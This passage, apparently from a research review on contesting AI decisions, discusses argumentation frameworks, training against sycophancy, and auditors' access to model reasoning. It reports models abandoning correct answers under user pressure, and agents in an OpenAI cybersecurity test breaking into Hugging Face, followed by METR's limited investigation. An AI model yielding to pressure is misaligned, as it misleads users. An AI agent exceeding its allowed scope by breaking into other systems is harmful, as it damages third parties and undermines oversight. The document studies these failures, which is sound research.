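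A person who contests a decision can expect the claim's strength to be recalculated, but the decision may not change. Without the witness, suppose the student leaves the matching answers alone and adds a second argument against the claim, with a strength of 0.5. The combined attack rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the claim's strength falls from 0.7 to 0.55, but the accusation still stands. That is often right, since a better argument can outweigh a good one.

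The choice of rule can also weaken a challenge in ways few users would guess. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a system for labelling sensors in heating and cooling equipment. Specialist agents argue over the right label, and a human reviewer can change their arguments. The system's rule puts every score through a function that gives an argument with no attackers or supporters a strength between 0.50 and 0.73. If a reviewer cut such an argument's base score to zero, its strength would still be 0.50. To remove a bad argument, the reviewer has to reject it outright, which Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge is a much stronger action than changing its score.

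### Letting a language model write the arguments

Freedman and colleagues' system, which they call an argumentative LLM, checks whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those.
2. A second prompt asks the model how valid each argument is, from 0% to 100%. These ratings become the base scores.
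3. DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim, and the system answers "true" if it is above 0.5.

In one test, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it had given a fallacious opposing argument a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the answer to "true".

The claim also needs a base score. The researchers either set it to a neutral 0.5 or had the model rate the claim directly. The table shows their results for the version with two arguments, averaged over seven models from 2024 or earlier, such as Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini. Half of the claims were true, so guessing would score 50%.

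| Claims | Asked directly | Chain of thought | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's own rating as start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 72% | 74% | 67% | 74% |
| Multi-step general knowledge | 66% | 68% | 60% | 66% |
| Medical exams | 60% | 62% | 55% | 58% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably to a chain of thought. That is roughly true of the results in the last column, but not of the version in which the arguments alone determine the answer. GPT-4o, which they tested only on the medical claims, scored 85% when asked directly, 74% with a neutral start and 83% with its own rating.

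Most of the method's accuracy comes from the model's initial rating of the claim, which a user can't argue with because the model gives no reasons for it. In the paper's opening example, about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, a supporting argument at 0.85 and an opposing one at 0.70 give a final strength of 0.75. From a neutral start, they would have given only 0.575, so the claim must have started at about 0.7 and the arguments barely moved it. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating without arguments, average accuracy was within about a point of the last column on all three sets.

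A newer model did even worse with this method. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on predicting outcomes from six collections of debates, such as which side won an argument before the US Supreme Court. The model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly, but only 65.7% with two arguments and 64.6% with the deeper version. A method designed for debates, in which the model argues from each speaker's standpoint, reached 78.4%. However, its claims started from the rating of a second model built to choose between fixed answers, which scored 77.0% by itself.

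Han and colleagues check claims against retrieved documents using a rule that accepts or rejects evidence instead of giving it a strength. When two documents contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. The rule accepts every document that nothing attacks, rejects those that an accepted document attacks, and repeats. Suppose A contradicts B and B contradicts C, with credibility scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The rule accepts A, rejects B, and then accepts C because its only attacker has been rejected. If a user shows that A's score should be 0.6, B now attacks A, so the rule accepts B and rejects A and C.

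With the rejected documents filtered out, this method beat ordinary retrieval in all six comparisons. But a language model still writes the final verdict after reading the evidence. If a user discredits document A, the model reads different evidence but can still give the same answer. The design that improves accuracy therefore gives up the guarantee that a successful challenge will change the answer.

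### Finding a change that would be enough

A person who disagrees with a result may not know which entry to challenge. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from the result the person wants. Its frameworks also give each link a weight from 0 to 1 for how relevant one argument is to another. The method changes each weight slightly, records how much the claim's strength moves, and then adjusts all the weights to bring that strength closer to the target. It repeats these steps until the strength is within 0.01 of the target.

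In the cheating example, the argument about matching answers would need a weight of 0.5 to bring the claim from 0.7 to the threshold. The student therefore has to show that the match is less than half as relevant as the school assumed. Yin and colleagues also prove which values a claim can reach when the weights change. In this example, the claim can take any value from 0.3, with full weight on the attack and none on the support, to 0.9, with the weights reversed, but no value outside that range.

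The range of scores a user can reach by changing weights can be narrow. In the paper's example, a recommender system scores a film at 0.827 and a user would prefer 0.3. Ignoring the acting, the film's strongest support, lowers the score only to 0.802. By the published figures, removing all the support and giving full weight to the one attack would still leave it at about 0.78. To reach 0.3, the user would have to contest the film's base score.

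The method reached its target in every test, but the tests used randomly generated frameworks and involved no users or language models. Every target was attainable because the researchers set it halfway between the highest and lowest attainable values. A method that always reaches its target will also reach it when the target is wrong. It can show a student what she would need to prove, but the school shouldn't accept the new weights just because they produce the answer she wants.

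### Corrections that carry over to later cases

An argumentative LLM writes new arguments for every case, so a correction to one case does not carry over to the next. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system that keeps one framework for each possible decision and shares it across cases. The paper tests ArgEval on treatment decisions for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

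First, a language model read four clinical guidelines, listed the treatments and wrote general arguments for and against each. Every argument came with a condition that a program can check. For instance, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or if the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of daily functioning. For each new patient, the model only extracts facts from the case description. The program discards the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD scores the treatments.

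The researchers tested 360 invented patients and nine treatments, and compared the scores with labels based on an oncologist's rules. The table shows how often they matched, with the range across the versions of each method:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| New arguments for each patient | 84.3% to 86.8% | 82.2% to 86.2% |
| Shared arguments (ArgEval) | 44.3% to 84.9% | 62.8% to 88.2% |

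The best version of ArgEval did slightly better than asking the model directly, and the worst did far worse, because a flaw in a shared framework affects every patient. The versions in which the model rated each treatment in advance did particularly badly, since a treatment can be good in general but wrong for a particular patient. The percentages also come from lenient scoring. A "recommended" label matches any score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe" matches 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" matches 0 to 0.5, so a system that always answered exactly 0.5 could apparently match every label.

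To test a correction, Dejl and colleagues took a version of ArgEval with a match rate of 80.1% and looked at one patient. It had ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. The arguments against the long course were correct, but the arguments for it outweighed them, so the researchers adjusted the scores. Surgery ranked too high because the model hadn't recognised that a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, met the framework's existing condition for not operating. The researchers fixed this by rewording the description of that condition.

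After these changes, the match rate across all patients rose to 87.8%, about the same as the rate from asking the model directly. Roughly 250 of the 3,240 labels went from not matching to matching. This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to similar cases.

Part of the gain came from the design of the test. The invented patients combined a few ages, tumour locations and other details in every possible way, so a third of them had a tumour in the thalamus and half were 75 or older. Real patients vary more, so one correction would probably help fewer of them. The researchers also knew the right labels and didn't test a mistaken correction, which would spread to later patients in the same way. A system with persistent corrections needs to check a decision before it becomes a precedent and keep every earlier version in the record, as Akhtar and Freeman propose.

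### Deciding from named concepts

Concept bottleneck models apply the same idea inside a neural network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) describes them, using knee X-rays as one example. The first part of the network estimates concepts that a doctor would recognise, such as bone spurs, and the second part grades the knee from those concepts alone. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that value and have the second part recompute the grade. Accuracy improved significantly when people corrected such mistakes. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) extends the approach to language models that classify and generate text.

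A correction has to enter the calculation, but it may not have a sensible effect, because the second part is usually learned from data. For example, the network might have learned to give the corrected concept almost no weight.

A concept's value can also leak information about something else. Suppose an essay grader stores "has a counter-argument" as a number between 0 and 1, and the first part of the network tends to assign 0.62 to elegant essays and 0.58 to clumsy ones. The second part can learn to treat that difference as a sign of style, so the grade depends on style even though style isn't on the list of concepts. Correcting a student's value to 1 also erases this signal, so her grade may change by an amount that has little to do with her counter-argument.

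Allowing only 0 or 1 closes most of that channel, but it reduces accuracy if the list leaves out something important. The first part can still mark the items to produce a particular grade. Argumentative LLMs have the same problem more openly, because their ratings of whole claims let the model's overall judgement affect the answer without going through the arguments.

### Translating a case into logic

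A language model can also translate a case into logic or a program and leave the reasoning to a solver, software that works out what follows from given rules. Freedman and colleagues cite Ishay and colleagues (2023), who had language models turn text into logical formulas for this purpose.

Suppose the lender imagined by Leofante and colleagues gave a solver its rule, which is to approve applicants who have a job and no career breaks and refuse everyone else. A language model reads an application and records "employed" and "career break", and the solver uses these facts to refuse the loan. If the model wrongly recorded a two-week holiday as a career break, the applicant can have that fact deleted, and the solver must then approve the loan. If the break was real, she has to contest the rule instead, and any exception the lender adds will also apply to later applicants.

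A solver can apply its rules correctly and still give a wrong answer if the model hasn't recorded all the relevant facts. Many solvers treat anything they can't prove as false, so if the model omits the fact that the applicant has a job, the solver will refuse her without any sign of a problem. The thalamus error in ArgEval was similar, in that the rule was right but the model didn't identify that it applied. To detect such a mistake, an applicant has to compare the recorded facts with what she wrote, because checking the logic won't reveal it.

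An objection may also not fit the structure. If the applicant's employer shut for three months and kept her contract open, neither "career break" nor "no career break" describes her well. She could explain this in a chat, but here her explanation can't be used until someone adds a new category.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All of these designs guarantee that the decision follows from the structure, but not that the model chose the right arguments, scored them fairly or translated the case correctly.

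In the cheating example, the student wins if her reply about the textbook scores at least 0.5. If a language model does the scoring and gives her 0.3, the claim stays at 0.58 and the accusation stands. The outcome depends on the model's judgment of her reply as much as it would in a chat, although she can see the 0.3 and dispute it. Akhtar and Freeman's system avoids this problem by assigning a base score of 0.85 to every argument a reviewer adds. Under DF-QuAD, a reply with that strength would clear the student whether or not she had quoted the textbook, so the system would be no better than a model that accepts every challenge.

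Bias can also affect the scores. In the nursing example, an argumentative version of GPT-3.5 might give "she is good at solving problems" a higher score because the candidate is a woman. The framework would correctly show that this argument determined the answer, but the argument would still not mention gender. Swapping the genders, as before, would reveal the difference in scores.

Supporters of these systems reasonably answer that mistakes in a structure are easier to find and fix than mistakes in a chat. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) calls for every argument to point to the passage it came from, so that people can spot unsupported ones. Freedman and colleagues suggest showing users only the most influential arguments when a framework is large. Akhtar and Freeman, whose agents currently score their own arguments, suggest having a different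 model do the scoring. They would also have assessors follow a written standard that begins with checking whether the cited source applies to the case. Because their system stores the arguments, an auditor can recompute a decision months later without running a language model.

These are proposals, and their benefits depend on people checking the entries. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting arguments might take longer than doing the work without help. Neither Freedman and colleagues nor Dejl and colleagues tested their systems with users, so it isn't known how often a person can find the wrong score among several plausible arguments. The students who checked mathematics solutions often missed the faulty step, even though those problems had a definite right answer.

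Writing new arguments for each glioblastoma patient took at least three times as much generated text as asking the model directly. ArgEval took less than half as much, because the model wrote the arguments only once. Shared frameworks therefore suit organisations that make the same kind of decision many times and have experts who can maintain the rules. For a single open-ended question, no framework is ready, so the user would have to check one that the model has just written.

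## Can models be trained to accept good objections and resist bad ones?

A fixed rule can guarantee that an accepted correction changes the decision, but someone still has to judge whether to accept the correction. In an ordinary conversation, the model makes that judgement, often badly, so researchers have tried to train models to judge corrections better.

### Two ways to get an objection wrong

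A model can err by accepting a bad objection or by rejecting a good one. Suppose 200 students contest the marks a model gave them, and 100 of them are right. Rejecting every appeal keeps all the correct marks but leaves 100 wrong ones in place. Granting every appeal fixes the 100 wrong marks but also changes the 100 correct ones. Granting 30% of appeals at random changes about 30 correct marks and leaves about 70 wrong ones in place. In each case the two error rates add up to 100%, as they do for any model that ignores whether the objection is sound.

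A model can therefore abandon fewer correct answers just by becoming more stubborn, or reject fewer valid corrections just by becoming more deferential. Training has improved its judgement only if the sum of these two error rates falls. An equivalent measure is the average of the share of correct answers the model keeps and the share of valid corrections it accepts. This average is 50% for a model that ignores the content of objections, and higher for one that can tell good objections from bad.

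The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to create much of the tendency to abandon answers when users object. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open models at different stages of training. Models rarely abandoned their stated answers before that training, but every model that had been through it did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

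*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes persuasion-balanced training, an early attempt to train both behaviours together. Models trained on dialogues about trivia questions in which one side tried to change the other's answer. Those trained only to resist got better at resisting but lost much of their ability to accept right answers, while those trained only to accept became easier to mislead. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy on an even mix of good and bad persuasion.

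### Measuring pressure and evidence separately

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models on common misconceptions, obscure facts, true-or-false claims and mathematics problems. After the model's first answer, the user applied pressure ("I think the answer is…", followed by a wrong answer and "Are you sure?") or supplied a reference note that supported the correct answer. In a third version, the user presented the same note as a personal view, beginning "I think". The two main measures are:

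yielding rate = correct answers abandoned under pressure ÷ all correct first answers

updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence ÷ all wrong first answers

The table gives averages over the four sets of questions, before any extra training:

| Model | Yielded to pressure | Updated after the note | Updated after the same note as the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
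| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

A reference work usually deserves more trust than a user's recollection, so some of the drop in the last column is reasonable. The drop is harder to defend on the mathematics problems, where the note was a worked solution that the model could check line by line. On these problems, Gemma corrected 76% of its wrong answers after the note, but only 52% when the user presented the same solution as a personal view.

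The updating rates are weaker evidence of reasoning than their name suggests. For example, when a model had named Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, the note began with "Max Bruch's Violin Concerto No. 1", so the model could copy the right name without reconsidering anything. The notes also never supported a wrong answer, so a model that accepted every note would get a perfect score. On the true-or-false claims, a model that switched after every message would score 100% for both yielding and updating. Llama-3.2-3B came close, with 97% for yielding and 87% for updating.

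### Training one behaviour can damage the other

Ma and colleagues then applied preference training in three versions. One taught the model to keep correct answers under pressure, one taught it to accept evidence, and one combined the two sets of examples. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. Each cell gives yielding, which should fall, and then updating after the note, which should rise:

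| Questions | Trained to resist pressure | Trained to accept evidence | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −26.6, +0.1 | +20.7, +7.8 | −20.8, +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9, +9.6 | −26.4, +11.5 | −46.9, +13.5 |
| True-or-false claims | −32.9, −53.7 | +4.2, −12.5 | −26.4, +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9, −18.3 | +11.7, +15.0 | +11.1, +7.3 |

The damage was clearest on the true-or-false claims. Training against pressure lowered yielding by 33 points, but it also lowered updating by 54 points after the note and by 49 points when the note was presented as the user's view. A developer who measured only yielding would have seen an improvement and missed the larger drop in updating.

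The same training improved both behaviours on obscure facts, so the trade-off is not universal. Across the four models, training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but at least one measure of updating got worse in nine of those 12. Some of these nine declines are probably noise. The misconception test had only 120 questions, so Llama-3.1-8B's 3-point drop in updating on user-framed notes amounts to about two questions. Qwen3-8B, which yielded least before training, yielded more on all four question sets afterwards, although the training was meant to make it resist.

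Training on both kinds of example improved every measure in nine of the 16 combinations of model and question set: three each for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, two for Llama-3.2-3B and one for Qwen. Good examples of both behaviours therefore help, but models don't reliably learn from them when to use each behaviour.

### Shared parts inside the model

The trade-off may arise because the two behaviours use the same parts of the network. Ma and colleagues used a fast approximation to activation patching to rank the network's individual units, called neurons, by their influence on each behaviour. On the misconception questions, the 50 most influential neurons for yielding and the 50 for updating shared 32 to 45, depending on the model. Each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two random sets of 50 would almost never share even one. The two kinds of message also moved the activations in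 similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.40 to 0.84 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

This agrees with the partial overlap that Shapira and colleagues found between the weights behind sycophancy and those behind following reliable sources. But in the new study, the researchers compared both pressure and evidence with a conversation that had no second message. Anything the model does whenever it receives another message, such as rereading the question or preparing a new answer, would therefore count towards the overlap. A neutral second message would have been a better baseline.

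The overlap is also incomplete, so the behaviours may be separable. Ma and colleagues subtracted the shared part from each direction and pushed the activations along what remained. The number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, though many of the gains were only one or two questions. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the two at the input instead. Its method prompts the model to identify which words are pressure and which are relevant information, then reduces the model's attention to the former and increases it to the latter. The method's success is therefore limited by how well the model can distinguish pressure from information.

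### Training a model to argue against itself

In both experiments by Ma and colleagues, a model could tell pressure from evidence by its form. Real objections are harder, because a wrong objection can come with an argument as detailed as a right one. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, train models on such cases with a method they call Self-Disagreement. For each question, one model does the following:

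1. It writes a first answer with its reasoning.
2. In a separate context, it sees the question and that answer and argues against it, even if the answer looks right. It doesn't know the correct answer.
3. Back in its original role, it reads the counter-argument and rules whether the counter-argument's final answer is correct.
4. It gives its own final answer.

A program then compares the answers with the known solution and calculates a reward:

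reward = *b* × final + 0.4 × ruling + first − 0.5 × surrender − 0.5 × refusal

Each term is 1 or 0. "Final" and "first" are 1 if those answers are correct, and "ruling" is 1 if the model judged the counter-argument's answer correctly. "Surrender" is 1 if a correct first answer became a wrong final one. "Refusal" is 1 if the first answer was wrong, the counter-argument's answer was right and the final answer was still wrong. The multiplier *b* is normally 1, but 2 when the first answer and the counter-argument's answer are both wrong, because the model must then find the correct answer itself. If the program can't read the first answer or the ruling, the whole reward becomes −0.75.

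| Situation | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| It was right and the counter-argument is wrong | Rejects it and keeps the answer | 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4 |
| | Accepts it | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| It was wrong and the counter-argument is right | Accepts it | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| | Rejects it and keeps the answer | −0.5 |
| Both were wrong | Rejects it and finds the right answer | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
| | Rejects it and stays wrong | 0.4 |

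A correct judgment earns 1.9 more reward than a wrong one, whether or not the counter-argument is right, so the reward alone favours neither stubbornness nor deference. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and training makes attempts with above-average reward for that group more likely. The counter-arguments earn no reward, so the model has no incentive to make them weak. The main Qwen3-8B run used 476 questions that the original model answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time.

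### The test with 17 challengers

Abbasloo and Cheng tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 327 other questions. Each model answered every question once, and 17 challengers argued against its answer: 15 outside models, a frozen copy of the original model, and the model itself in its critic role. Some challenges were right and others were wrong.

Before training, both models often gave in to the challenger, whether or not the challenger was right. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen ended on the correct answer only 53.3% of the time and Gemma only 25.1%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, the figures were 84.1% for Qwen and 93.2% for Gemma.

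Three blinded judge models reviewed 121 cases in which an original model had given up a correct answer when challenged, and they found genuine reasoning in none of them. The model had either adopted the challenger's answer without any valid counterpoint or just restated the challenge. The judges also found no genuine reasoning in 49% of 89 cases in which an original model had corrected a wrong answer.

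Abbasloo and Cheng also trained comparison models without counter-arguments, teaching them to answer correctly, revise their own answers or judge their own answers. These models gave better first answers but gave up correct ones about as often as before. Against 11 of the strongest challengers, the share of correct answers given up was 25 percentage points lower for Qwen and 36 points lower for Gemma with Self-Disagreement than the average for the comparison models. Self-Disagreement trained each model on arguments it had written itself, but the reduction also held against outside models. Using a larger model to write the training arguments gave no better results.

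The content of the arguments mattered. One variant for Qwen used the same vague passage, warning of "a subtle oversight somewhere", as every counter-argument. This raised final accuracy on nine public question sets by 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the full method. However, the passage could never be a valid correction, so this variant also gave the model no practice at accepting one.

### What happened to good objections?

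The trained models also accepted far fewer valid corrections. Qwen's acceptance rate fell from 84.1% to 53.3%, and Gemma's from 93.2% to 55.4%.

Final accuracy still rose, from 63.5% to 75.8% for Qwen and from 52.1% to 67.4% for Gemma. But in the trained Qwen's results, wrong challenges to correct answers outnumbered right challenges to wrong answers by about three to one, so resisting challenges usually helped. It would have scored 72.9% if it had kept all its first answers. The trained Gemma would have scored 58.4%, so less of its gain comes from simply resisting challenges.

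A stricter comparison gives the original and trained models identical first answers and challenges. It also includes the original model with an instruction to keep its answer unless the challenger proves it wrong "beyond doubt":

| Model | Kept correct answers | Accepted valid corrections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to keep its answer | 59.5% | 81.1% | 70.3% |
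| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 24.8% | 93.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to keep its answer | 30.9% | 92.2% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 63.0% | 76.2% |

The average rose for both models, a lot for Gemma and modestly for Qwen, so both learned to distinguish good challenges from bad ones. Abbasloo and Cheng also biased the original models towards their first answers until they switched as rarely as the trained ones. The trained models' averages were still 7 to 18 points higher, so they had learned which answers to keep, as well as to keep more of them.

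Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often objections are right. By the figures in the table, the original Qwen does better than the trained one when more than about 58% of disputes are valid corrections. For Gemma, the threshold is about 68%. If 80% of appeals were valid, the original Qwen would settle 78% of them correctly and the trained one 65%. This assumes that the models would treat people's objections as they treated the challengers', but it shows why a model that scores better in tests could still handle appeals worse.

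Developers can adjust the balance between resisting bad objections and accepting good ones. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for refusing valid corrections from 0.5 to 2, Qwen kept its correct answers 5.3 points less often and accepted valid corrections 6.5 points more often. The average of the two barely changed, so the higher penalty did not make Qwen better at judging objections. A school might still prefer that setting if it thinks wrongly refusing an appeal is worse than giving an undeserved mark.

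Rewarding the ruling had a similar effect. Qwen kept more correct answers and accepted fewer corrections with the full method than with a version that required a ruling but didn't reward it, and the average stayed about the same.

Abbasloo and Cheng also tested the model that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues released, which was based on Llama-3.1-8B. Its rate of keeping correct answers was 15 points higher than the original Llama's, but its rate of accepting valid corrections was 15 points lower, so the average of the two stayed at 54%. A Llama trained with Self-Disagreement reached 60%. The two trained models had different training data, and the test questions were harder than the trivia used in persuasion-balanced training. Still, a balance learned on short factual answers apparently didn't carry over to arguments about longer problems.

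### Do the two studies conflict?

Ma and colleagues conclude that training models not to give in to bad objections can make them worse at accepting good ones, while Abbasloo and Cheng present a method, Self-Disagreement, that improves how models respond to challenges. Their results conflict less than their conclusions because they use different measures. Ma and colleagues count a trade-off whenever one behaviour improves and the other gets worse. By that rule, Self-Disagreement produced a large trade-off in both models. Abbasloo and Cheng mainly report final accuracy, which can rise when a gain on common cases outweighs a loss on rarer ones.

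The tasks also differ. Ma and colleagues gave models either a bare assertion or a reliable note, so a model could have passed their test by believing every note and ignoring every bare assertion. Abbasloo and Cheng's models had to judge arguments that looked alike, which is harder and closer to a real dispute. Qwen3-8B abandoned only 17% of its correct answers after a bare assertion but 47% after a wrong argument, though the questions also differed. A model that resists "are you sure?" may therefore still give way to a user who argues well.

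The difference in training may explain why Self-Disagreement improved judgement more consistently. Ma and colleagues trained on a fixed set of about 1,200 to 1,800 combined examples, drawn from each model's behaviour before training. Self-Disagreement gives the model new arguments against its current answers throughout training, and the reward depends on whether each one is right.

Another possible factor is how much the model can write before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that giving way and correcting errors rise and fall together when replies are too short for a model to finish reasoning, but not when it has enough space. Abbasloo and Cheng allowed up to 4,096 tokens per reply in training. Running both methods on the same questions with short and long replies would show how much the length limit matters.

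### Training on small corrections to the reasoning

Self-Disagreement rewards a whole attempt, so the model gets no information about which sentence went wrong. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes training on the exact point of failure. The method is designed to make models follow instructions about how to reason, not to handle objections. But someone who contests an answer may give such an instruction, for example to check the third paragraph before marking the essay.

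Suppose the instruction is to reason in Chinese, and the model begins in English. An editor (either a script or GPT-5) finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible. The model continues from there, and the editor does the same at the next violation. Training then raises the probability of only the replacement text. Replacements average less than two tokens each, so the model still writes most of the reasoning itself.

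Qwen3-32B originally followed such instructions in 13% of its reasoning. Training on fresh edits, collected from the model as it trained, raised this to 97%, while training on a fixed set of edits raised it to 87%. Training on the full text of the same edited reasoning raised it to only 40%. Imitating complete GPT-5 answers raised it to 92% but lowered accuracy on olympiad mathematics from 61% to 43%, while the model trained on fresh edits scored 59%. On new kinds of instruction, the model trained on fixed edits did better, with 68% compared with 34% for fresh edits.

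Most of these instructions concerned form, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. A more relevant experiment trained the model to draft a response, review it against a requirement and revise it if necessary. The original model never completed this procedure, but the trained one did in 92% of responses. Accuracy rose from 85% to 96% on prompts with a single requirement of a kind seen in training. Accuracy didn't improve on unfamiliar kinds of requirement.

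The model learned to write a review nearly every time, but its reviews missed most errors. Of 631 drafts that broke a requirement, it flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it repaired about one faulty draft in nine. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest next applying their method to substantive mistakes in reasoning. The edits could then come from objections that a qualified person has upheld, and the corrections would carry over to new conversations because training on them changes the model's weights.

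### Does a better final answer mean better reasons?

The Self-Disagreement reward doesn't check the model's reasons. A model earns 1.4 for accepting a valid correction, whether it was persuaded by a sound argument or the challenger's answer just looked more familiar. The ruling also considers only whether the challenger's answer is correct, so the model earns the full reward for accepting a counter-argument that reaches the right answer by a false rule.

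A model could learn when to change its answer without learning to explain why. According to Abbasloo and Cheng, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' own analysis suggests that persuasion-balanced training teaches models to compare how likely the competing answers are and adopt the likelier one. That can be a good policy, but the paragraph a model writes about the user's argument might still have no effect on its choice. In fact-checking, preference training on edited checklists similarly made Qwen3-8B more accurate but no more responsive to the edits.

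In one check, Abbasloo and Cheng biased the original models towards ruling that the challenger was wrong. The rulings changed, but the final answers didn't, so the written ruling apparently did not determine those models' answers, even though it came first. They report this test only for the original models. Repeating it on the trained models would show whether the reward had made the answer depend on the ruling or had improved each separately.

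The judges' findings leave the same gap, because they didn't rate cases in which a trained model accepted a correction, which matter most to someone with a valid objection. They did rate 590 cases in which trained models kept their answers, and on comparable questions the share judged to lack genuine reasoning fell from 20% to 13%. Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge that the judges saw only the visible text.

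To test a trained model's reasons for accepting an objection, an auditor could give it two counter-arguments that reach the same correct answer, one sound and one with a flawed step. If the model accepts both equally often and praises the logic of both, the argument probably had little to do with its decision.

All of this training also depends on questions with known answers. For disputes about, say, an essay's style, people would have to decide which objections were good before training a model to accept them.

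## What access and legal rights do people have when they contest a deployed system?

A bank that assesses loan applications with a language model can rerun the model as often as it likes, but the applicant usually just gets a letter. She doesn't see the bank's instructions to the model, the record the bank gave the model or the reasoning the model wrote. Her access depends on what the developer and the bank let her see, and on what the law requires the bank to tell her.

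### What each level of access allows

| Access | What a challenger can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Reword an objection, try a false one, ask the question the other way round | Hundreds of repeats, control over earlier turns |
| Programming interface | Repeat each version many times, change one fact at a time, write the earlier turns | The raw reasoning of most closed models |
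| Full reasoning text | See which facts and steps the model wrote down | Whether those steps affected the answer |
| Reasoning the challenger can edit and continue | Correct a step, delete what follows, resample from any point | Whether the model noticed the edit |
| Weights and activations | Change what the model computes without changing the text | Reasons too vague to have a calculable consequence |

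These levels describe access to a model, but a deployed system also includes the bank's own instructions and documents, and the bank may apply a threshold to the result. An applicant who pastes her details into a public chatbot built on the same model is therefore testing a different system. She may get an idea for an objection, but the bank can fairly reply that its own system behaves differently.

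### What a summary hides

Anthropic and OpenAI show at most a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders can't edit the original text. Models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, output the whole chain of thought, and anyone who runs them can change it. A company that builds a product on one of these models can still hide the reasoning from its customers.

Suppose the housing office's model writes in its reasoning that the tenant is behind on her rent and that the leak is slow, but the summary mentions only the leak. The tenant can't tell that the summary left something out. Even if she suspected that the reasoning mentioned her rent, she couldn't delete that sentence and let the model continue, or cut the text just before it and have the model generate a new continuation. Pasting a corrected summary into the chat wouldn't have the same effect, because the model would treat it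 as a message from her.

The full text wouldn't settle the matter either, since models often leave out what influenced them. It would at least show her which point to test first.

### What METR obtained from OpenAI

Outside auditors sometimes get much more access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders study the agents' reasoning. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access.

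The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access.

OpenAI's first selection contained about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI added a larger set by searching for any use of the agents' main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor who receives only what a company selects needs a check like this.

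METR's investigators could read the reasoning but couldn't experiment with the model that wrote most of it, because OpenAI had deactivated it. That model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. Nobody could rerun a disputed step, edit it or sample alternatives. METR could compare what the agents wrote with what they did, which is useful evidence of their motives, but it couldn't test whether the stated reasons had produced the actions.

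The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, and many were millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did much of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the incident were running on that model. It made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR saw no sign that it had lied but couldn't rule that out.

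OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

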